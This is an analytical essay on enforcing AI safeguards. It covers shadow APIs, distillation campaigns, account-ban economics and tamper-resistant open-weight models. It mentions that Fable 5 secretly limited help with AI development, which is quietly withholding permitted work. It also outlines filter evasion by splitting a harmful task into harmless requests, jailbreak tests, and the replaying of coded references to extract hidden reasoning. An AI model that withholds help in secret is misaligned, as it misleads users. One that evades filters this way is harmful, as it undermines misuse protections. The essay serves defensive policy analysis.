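The history of ad blocking suggested that server-side checks would last because a user can't remove them and still get the answer. So far, that has been right for the few dangers that Anthropic's strongest filters cover. Bypasses exist, but no publicly known one has defeated these filters as broadly as the hypervisor method defeated Denuvo, whose protection it bypassed on almost every game within months. By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a bypass it would rate as critical for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

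The public record probably makes the filters look somewhat better than they are. Game crackers announce their successes, so Denuvo's failures become public. Someone who gets help with a weapon from an AI model is unlikely to announce it, and the provider may never find out.

A filter against biological weapons also has to meet a higher standard than YouTube's ad checks. A filter that takes an expert 30 hours to defeat will discourage nearly everyone, but perhaps not the few people it matters most to stop. If they persist, the provider has to rely on noticing them during those 30 hours.

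### What a filter can't see

A filter can check only the traffic that passes through it. Trajectory Labs initially reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's cyber filters, but Anthropic decided that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had asked Fable 5.1 only for separate pieces of help that the policy allows, without revealing the target or the overall aim. Six of these attempts produced no working exploit. The other four eventually did, but a less capable model had to supply the most dangerous steps.

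Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. That is believable for this test, which used publicly documented flaws. It would be less reassuring if an attacker needed something only the stronger model could provide.

Each request was acceptable by itself, so a filter strict enough to stop this would also block a lot of normal programming. Searching the stored records might reveal the connection, though less easily if the attacker used several accounts. If the other model belonged to another company or ran on the attacker's own computer, Anthropic would have no record of the steps that made the result dangerous.

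## Can providers police proxies and resellers?

Providers can close the accounts behind a proxy, but proxy operators have usually replaced them quickly and cheaply. Bans therefore make unauthorised access somewhat more expensive but usually don't stop it. They would work better if new accounts were harder to get, but the obvious ways to restrict accounts require providers to learn more about all their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

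### What a proxy hides

A proxy replaces the user's identity, region and history with its own, so a banned user can return with a clean record. If the provider bans the proxy's account, the user only has to wait for the operator to switch to another one. The model's refusals and the provider's filters still apply to the user.

Refusals and filters help least when the right answer depends on who is asking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller's account, opened with a randomly generated email address and run through American servers that hid its location. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour having Claude draft a grant application for a state-associated laboratory to study orthopoxviruses, which include the smallpox virus.

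Anthropic's biology filter didn't block the application. The research could help somebody weaken a virus or make one more dangerous, and Anthropic had designed the filter mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. The company concluded that it can't offer this kind of help safely without knowing something about the scientist and the institution, both of which a proxy conceals.

Proxies also help with ordinary fraud. A Chinese app studio used them to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps, and in two weeks these personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of any role-playing app and didn't reveal that the apps promised their users real people.

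Some resellers and criminals use stolen keys instead of opening accounts. Microsoft has sued a group that it says used stolen keys to resell access to its Azure cloud service. In one of Anthropic's cases, an extortion gang used a victim's key for about three weeks, so owners don't always notice the theft quickly, even though it may raise their bills.

### What shadow APIs actually sell

The best evidence about the resale market comes from Zhang and colleagues, who audited shadow APIs, the paid proxies that claim to sell access to a named model. They began with 2,113 papers with public code from two AI conferences. Among these, 92 projects used language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects containing the shadow APIs' web addresses, which led them to more shadow APIs, and repeated the search until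 they found no new ones.

The study covered 17 services, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of them. Most of those papers' authors worked in places where providers restrict access, such as China, so many were probably trying to do ordinary research with a model they couldn't buy directly.

A shadow API is easy to set up. Eleven of the 17 services ran on open-source relay software, mostly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI. The software manages a stock of keys, routes each request and retries any that fail. An operator with enough keys can therefore lose one without customers noticing.

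Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. A provider's lawyers would therefore have more trouble contacting these operators than they had with OpenCode, whose developer was known.

For the technical tests, Zhang and colleagues chose three popular services and bought access through each to eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent the same questions to these endpoints and to the developers' own APIs, then compared the answers.

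Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83 percent) failed the identity test, known as fingerprinting. When the researchers ran the test on endpoints they had set up themselves, honest endpoints failed about 3 percent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so errors in the test are unlikely to explain 11 failures.

The test is less convincing about which model a service had substituted. At two services, it identified the supposed GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet these endpoints scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, where a model that small should have done far worse. The services may have sent only some requests to a substitute, or the test may have misidentified the substitute.

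A genuine model can also perform badly through a proxy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly through the official API, but only about 37 percent through the shadow APIs. The fingerprinting test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services saved money by reducing or switching off the reasoning the model does before answering. Price had no detectable relationship with the loss of accuracy, so customers couldn't protect themselves by paying more.

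Shadow APIs gave more harmful answers than official APIs in some tests and less harmful ones in others. The researchers tried several jailbreaks and had another model score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. Under another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through one shadow API, both very low. Someone seeking dangerous help may therefore get worse help from a shadow API than from the provider. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a service has added safeguards, since a weaker model may write less useful answers.

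When a reseller substitutes GLM-4 for the GPT-5 a customer paid for, OpenAI's content rules don't apply, because the customer isn't using OpenAI's model. OpenAI may still get the blame for the bad answers.

The audit covers a small part of the market. Zhang and colleagues found the 17 services through academic code, so services that cater to hobbyists or criminals may differ. They tested three services between September and December 2025, and didn't test Claude. The tests can't show how a service obtained its access, or whether it changed models the following week. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time of writing, but the researchers didn't find out why, so the closures aren't evidence that providers' bans work.

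### Copying a model through its answers

A proxy's customer may want the answers to train another model, which is called distillation. This is a little like recording a film from the screen, because the provider can keep the model's weights secret but has to hand over the answers. A competitor can learn a good deal from millions of them.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this. By its count, they had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

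Most individual requests looked harmless. A typical one told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any bank or shop might ask for. It was suspicious only because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts.

The companies bought their access from commercial proxy services, which spread the traffic over many accounts on Anthropic's API and on other companies' cloud platforms. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

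Anthropic connected the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing, internet addresses and other data attached to the requests. It says it traced the accounts in the DeepSeek case to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. But Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions too, and that Google documented similar attempts against Gemini. OpenAI's and Google's claims make the general pattern more believable, although all three companies have an interest in restraining Chinese competitors.

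The campaigns Anthropic reported later in the year were much larger. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, so banning one customer's supplier can inconvenience several others, at least briefly.

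A company can distill a model without having an account for the provider to close, by buying transcripts from proxy operators. These operators can read everything that passes through their servers, and some save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax used a shell company to run its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

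Anthropic says two of the companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers under their own models' names and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The services that Zhang and colleagues tested seem to have done the opposite, selling cheap models under the names of expensive ones. In both cases, customers couldn't tell which company was receiving their data. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company exposed working passwords to Anthropic while believing he was using Moonshot's model.

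### How much does distillation matter?

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

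China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment on Anthropic's June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said that distillation was a standard technique and that Anthropic was trying to hold back Chinese competitors.

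The complaint is about using fake accounts to copy someone else's model, so Tian doesn't answer it by pointing out that distillation is standard. Anthropic also says distillation is standard, and AI companies regularly use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

It is harder to say how much the Chinese companies' progress depends on distillation. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation improved a model significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The campaigns therefore probably helped. But the companies also have their own engineers, data and computers, and nobody outside them knows how good their models would have been without distillation. EconoTimes points out that the published figures measure traffic to Claude, not the role of distillation in China's AI industry.

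Anthropic and the agencies also have reasons to emphasise it. Anthropic supports US export controls on advanced chips. Some people take the rapid progress of Chinese models as a sign that the controls have failed, while Anthropic argues that much of this progress came from copying.

The advisory also contains at least one mistake. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. This is a reason for caution about the word "core", though it doesn't disprove the main accusation.

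### What does a ban cost the other side?

Anthropic's figures from February allow a rough calculation. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is about 667 exchanges per account. Let *c* be the cost of setting up a new account and *n* the number of exchanges it provides before it closes. The need to replace accounts then adds this much to each exchange:

added cost = c / n

Suppose, for illustration, that an account costs $5, including the email address, the phone number and somebody's time. Spread over 667 exchanges, that adds 0.75 cents to the cost of each. If Anthropic closes accounts twice as fast, each account provides half as many exchanges and the added cost doubles to 1.5 cents.

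The other campaigns that Anthropic has described vary a lot:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account | Added cost at $5 per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 24,000 | 16 million | 667 | 0.75 cents |
| Alibaba, April to June | 25,000 | 29 million | 1,160 | 0.43 cents |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 267 | 1.9 cents |
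| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | 2,823 | 0.18 cents |
| Moonshot, customer requests relayed over ten days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 56 | 9 cents |

Most of these counts are approximate, and some accounts may still have been open when Anthropic stopped counting. If so, those accounts provided more exchanges than the table shows, and the added cost was even lower.

Zhang and colleagues give the official price of GPT-5 as $10 per million output tokens. At that price, a long answer of 20,000 tokens costs 20 cents, so an extra 0.75 cents raises the cost by less than 4 percent. An operator who pays with stolen cards avoids the 20 cents, and the fake account may be his main expense, but he can still offer his customers a large discount.

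Anthropic now closes some accounts within two hours of an attack. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, about 3,500 accounts handled nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 71 per account every two hours. If each account cost $5, closing every one after two hours would add about 7 cents to the attacker's cost per exchange. To add a dollar, Anthropic would have to close each account after five exchanges. It could rarely do that fairly, because the evidence of distillation is a pattern in an account's exchanges, and five are hardly enough to show one.

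The alternative is to raise *c*. If an account cost $200, the 24,000 accounts in the February report would have cost $4.8 million instead of $120,000, adding 30 cents per exchange. That might ruin a reseller whose customers want low prices, but a large AI company could probably afford it. DeepSeek has put the training cost of one of its models at $5.6 million, a figure the US agencies call misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

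The formula also assumes that an operator can buy as many accounts as he wants at the same price. If each account requires something in limited supply, such as a different person's passport, the price rises as he buys more. At some point he can't replace accounts as fast as the provider closes them, and bans then reduce his traffic as well as raising his costs.

### What could make accounts scarce?

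**Identity checks.** In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through the API. Somebody at the organisation had to submit a government identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The limit on reuse matters most, because without it a fraudster could open thousands of accounts with one passport.

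Anthropic uses identity checks more selectively. If its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the customer to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for its student, security research and start-up programmes, because proxy operators often used them to open accounts.

A passport check establishes who opened an account but not who uses it afterwards. Proxy operators can pay people to verify accounts and hand them over, as money launderers do with bank accounts. They can also use stolen or forged documents, or register a company. MiniMax's shell company had no obvious link to its owner, and most of the accounts Moonshot used for relaying appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

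Identity checks pose a considerable privacy risk. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and a check can attach a legal name to all of it. Copies of documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. Checking only suspicious accounts exposes fewer people to these risks, but it puts the burden on anyone who resembles a proxy, including travellers and people who use a virtual private network (VPN) to protect their privacy. Some honest users don't have an accepted document.

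A provider could refuse virtual and prepaid cards, or limit how many accounts can share a card. The first group of accounts that Alibaba used relied on virtual cards, along with disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, which helped Anthropic connect them. But a careful operator can avoid sharing cards, and neither control stops a thief who uses somebody else's key, because the victim has already passed the checks.

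It may be better to restrict what a new account can do. If a provider allows only a small number of requests in the first week, *n* falls for an account that lasts less than a week, and the provider doesn't have to know the customer's name. Operators could respond by opening accounts early and letting them age, but that ties up money and gives the provider time to notice them. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions used more than one person plausibly could. A start-up that suddenly becomes popular may look much the same, so it would need a quick way to get its limit raised.

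Refusing certain cards also excludes some people without ordinary bank accounts, as well as people who don't want a chatbot subscription to appear on a shared bank statement. A usage limit is less intrusive, and most honest newcomers only have to wait a short time.

**Sharing signals between companies.** A fraudster can use the same card, phone number or server to open accounts with several providers. If Anthropic tells OpenAI and Google what it has found, he may lose all of these accounts at once and can no longer spread his costs over them. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In the dating-app case, it gave its findings to the companies whose models the same apps had used to write replies and make pictures.

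Sharing also helps when no single company has all the evidence. A distiller who sends 1,000 requests to each of five providers is less conspicuous to any one of them than a distiller who sends all 5,000 to one provider. The agencies' advisory recommends comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the intermediaries that combine several companies' models.

Sharing bans risks creating a blacklist that nobody outside the industry can inspect. A customer banned by one company by mistake can go to another, but if companies share the ban, he may lose access to every good model without learning why or whom to ask for a correction. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing scrambled card numbers and the addresses of known proxy servers but not names or conversations, by letting entries expire, and by treating a match as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

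**Duties on cloud platforms and licensed routers.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their clouds, and routers such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models through a single account. The proxy networks Anthropic described in February used both Anthropic's API and cloud platforms, and the advisory says some aggregators automatically obscure data about the user. Strict checks on a provider's own site will therefore have limited effect if a fraudster can get the same model from a less careful partner.

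In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It designed the rule mainly for rented computing power, but a similar duty could cover access to AI models. Providers can also impose such a duty by contract, and Anthropic's regional limits and OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries already partly do this.

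A router could help providers police misuse without revealing its customers' names by giving each customer a random but permanent identifier and sending it with every request. The provider could then recognise repeated misuse and ask the router to block that customer, while only the router would know who the customer was. This would undo much of the concealment that a proxy normally provides. But the provider could also link all of a customer's requests, which may be enough to identify someone who mentions their employer and home town.

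Shadow APIs would ignore such a duty, since they already break the providers' terms. But if the clouds and licensed routers became as strict as the providers, shadow APIs would need more stolen keys and fake consumer accounts to get access, and both are less reliable than a business account at a careless cloud company.

### Making the answers less useful to copy

Providers can also reduce what a distiller learns from each account. Distillers particularly want reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out its answer. Claude doesn't normally show the full trace, but Anthropic's servers sent back a coded reference to it so that Claude could continue its earlier reasoning in the next request. Moonshot saved these references, started new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

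Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* describes the safeguards. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with certain Claude models, which was a common way to get the models to reveal their reasoning. A filter blocks other attempts, such as requests to translate the reasoning into another language. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by some of its most accurate filters, so testing what those filters block costs money.

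The reduction probably overstates how much the distillers have lost. It is Anthropic's own estimate of the reasoning extracted from its platform, and Anthropic can't count extraction that it doesn't notice. The distillers also still get the answers and a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, the first scored 80.4 percent and the second 71.8 percent, so a distiller who gets only summaries can still train a model that programs well.

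Anthropic says these safeguards have turned away trillions of tokens' worth of paid traffic from distillers, which it calls a meaningful loss of revenue. Some developers have also had to rewrite their software, and a small number of honest requests are blocked but still charged for. 许 reports that Anthropic wants other providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to a model with weaker ones. Zhipu had already done this over the summer, when it gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5 and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

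The US agencies suggest going further by subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers so that they learn less. This is attractive because it would be hard to detect, but wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic's customers objected in June when Fable 5 secretly limited its help with AI development, and they would probably object to this too.

Hidden reasoning and altered training data do little to stop the proxy's other customers. Someone who wants working malware can use Claude's answer without seeing the reasoning behind it.

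## What can be enforced once a model's weights are public?

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer enforce its usage policy on people who run the model themselves. It can leave some dangerous knowledge out of the model before releasing it, and in experiments this has lasted much longer than safeguards added afterwards. Payment companies, courts and hosting sites can also pressure businesses that distribute altered models or sell access to them. This pressure makes harmful versions less convenient to use but rarely gets rid of them.

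Safeguards on a closed model can keep a dangerous ability away from the public for only a few months, because the best open-weight models are about that far behind the best closed ones.

### A file without a lock

An open-weight model is the closest thing in AI to a song sold without DRM. People can copy it, alter it and run it in any frontend, and its creator never sees their prompts. Once someone has removed its refusals through further training, everyone else can download the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

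The creator can't repair a released model either. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched everyone back to the earlier version. It couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. OpenAI could replace the copy on the site, but anyone who had already downloaded the old one could keep using it.

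Companies that host the largest models keep a little control over how they are used, because few people can run such models at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Even at four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a top consumer graphics card. Most people will therefore buy access to a model this size from a company that runs it, and that company can filter requests and close accounts. Those controls don't apply to someone who rents the hardware and installs the model himself, or who runs a smaller model on a laptop or phone.

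A creator that first offers a model on its own servers has a last chance to fix problems before it publishes the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers assessed K3 in the interval. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 helped with offensive hacking and that its safeguards didn't prevent this, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot published the weights as promised.

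### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that retraining can't easily undo. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. One version, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text and is meant to leave its other processing unchanged. Other methods simulate tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it.

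Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But Casper and colleagues found that even the best lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.) Defences that lasted longer usually damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites researchers who reversed such defences with fewer than 100 examples.

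Part of the trouble is that each team designs its own tests. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a shared set of tests and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Few companies run tests like these before a release. Casper and colleagues knew of published results for only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons. The stricter version of their filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8 percent of the documents used in the main phase of training. In a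 milder version, a small classifier re-examined the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the models with public multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology, rather than real weapons knowledge. Many of these questions were easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four options got 46 percent right, while random guessing should get 25 percent. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second test, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

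The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. They also did not regain the missing knowledge after further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking. This resistance is useful because many honest users retrain models and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

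Ten thousand steps isn't much in absolute terms. Somebody who can run 100 can usually run thousands more, which Casper and colleagues estimate might cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training text would be harder to obtain than computing power. They point out that the public questions and accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, though they contain only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. A government could easily pay that much, but it's probably beyond a lone amateur's budget.

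Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages. A model that can search the web might find what its training left out, though O'Brien and colleagues note that its user could have searched for it too.

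Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping out detailed knowledge than for changing general behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models still didn't reliably resist producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. Even with scientific knowledge, success depends on how the filtering is done. Casper and colleagues mention that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective.

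### Does the ignorance last?

Later experiments have mostly been encouraging, though they used small models and medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a biology article could stay in the training data without its medical passages. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to reducing the computing power to only about one-thirtieth.

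The effect grew with model size. This is good news if the trend continues, because the models that worry people most are far larger. But Kimi K3 has over 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment, and the trend could change well before that scale.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering by adjusting the model at intervals during training to make it worse at predicting medical text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone did.

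Researchers also disagree about why filtering works. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that two models can give identical answers but relearn a subject at different speeds because of how their weights are arranged. In tests on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, this effect could cancel or reverse the advantage of filtering. The tests covered only particular attacks with a limited budget, so they don't show that filtering is useless. But they mean that a developer can't predict how quickly a model could learn a subject just from knowing that its training data left the subject out.

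Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants) when training the model on DNA sequences, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research in which further training on the missing genomes improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities. Nobody knows how capable Evo 2 would have been without the filter, so it is hard to say how much protection remained.

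I think filtering training data is the best safeguard available for open-weight models, but a company shouldn't release a model it considers dangerous just because it filtered the data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends combining filtering with other defences, partly because researchers still don't know which training text produces which abilities.

### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking

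Moonshot tried something similar with cyberattacks in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. It launched the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot then measured how often different models could exploit real software flaws:

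| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But this cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than K3. DeepSeek's model, which anyone can download, is slightly better at hacking than the released model.

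One likely reason for the modest effect is that Moonshot wanted an excellent programming model, and such a model will probably contain a good deal of knowledge about breaking software.

The removal also seems to have come late. Moonshot's Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so the new model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues removed their material before training began. Moonshot's percentages apply to the model as released, and someone could train it further to restore some of the missing skill.

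### What the licences ask for

Many open-weight models come with a licence that forbids certain uses. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, which became popular in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its licence forbids using the model to break the law, harm children or give medical advice, among other things. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. Meta's licences for its Llama models forbid a similar list of uses, and require very large companies to ask for separate permission.

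Models with public weights aren't open source in the strict sense if their licences restrict how they can be used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces the standard definition, which doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against any person, group or field of work. A ban on military use or medical advice would break that rule.

Model creators have rarely enforced their use restrictions, and Henderson and Lemley knew of no lawsuits over them. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that its policy prohibited this, but it had no account to close and little prospect of making the researchers stop.

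In 2023, somebody leaked the first LLaMA model, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them, but the weights kept circulating through file-sharing networks. It also isn't settled whether copyright protects weights at all.

To enforce a licence, a creator has to discover the forbidden use, prove that it involves their model and find the person responsible. Casper and colleagues describe two techniques that may help with the proof: statistical tests that estimate whether two models share an origin, and watermarks hidden in the weights. These could expose a company that sells a product based on somebody else's model, because outsiders can examine the product. They are of little use against someone who runs the model at home and doesn't share the results.

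Commercial conditions are the easiest to enforce. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. A company that large is easy to notice, and its own lawyers will probably insist that it comply.

### Civitai and the payment companies

A model's creator may have little power over it after release, but other companies can still make it harder to distribute or sell. One example is Civitai, a website where people share open-weight image models and small add-ons that teach a model a new style, object or face. Some add-ons let anyone make fake pictures of a particular real person, often pornographic ones. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models and add-ons of this kind, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost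 15 million times, and 96 percent of the models and add-ons depicted women.

Civitai had rules against sexual images of real people but allowed the add-ons themselves. In spring 2025, its card payment processors objected to some of the site's content. Civitai tightened its rules, but its card processor still dropped it in May. Later that month, Civitai banned all content depicting real people, including the add-ons it had tolerated for years, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws.

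The ban removed a large public catalogue where people could search for a face, view sample pictures and download the add-on, but it didn't remove the copies people had already saved. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues note that sites like Hugging Face have so many models to check that they can struggle to find and remove those that violate their policies.

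Payment companies are effective partly because they don't have to prove anything in court, which also makes them dangerous to lawful businesses. In July 2025, similar pressure led the game shops Steam and itch.io to remove or hide many adult games, including legal ones. A developer who loses income this way may have nobody to appeal to.

### "Nudify" apps

Nudify apps turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude. Many use open-weight image models, but customers don't need to know anything about models because a website or phone app does everything for a few dollars. The operator needs a host, a way to take payments and perhaps a place in an app store, and each gives somebody a chance to interfere.

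In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, which together had received 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, but others remained popular. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudify sites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of them, and 54 used Google's login system.

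Apple and Google prohibit such apps in their stores but haven't kept them out. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens in each store, and the companies removed many of them only after the group or journalists asked about them.

These efforts are still worthwhile, because many people who use nudify apps wouldn't work hard to find another way. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if he has to install an image model and learn to use it. The same efforts would do little to stop someone planning a biological attack, who doesn't need an easy-to-use website and would be willing to spend months on the project.

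### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open model, it counts the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score on an index of many tests to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights became public |
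|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. For judging safeguards, the more relevant figure is the 64 days during which people who wanted this level of general ability had to use a closed model and accept its safeguards.

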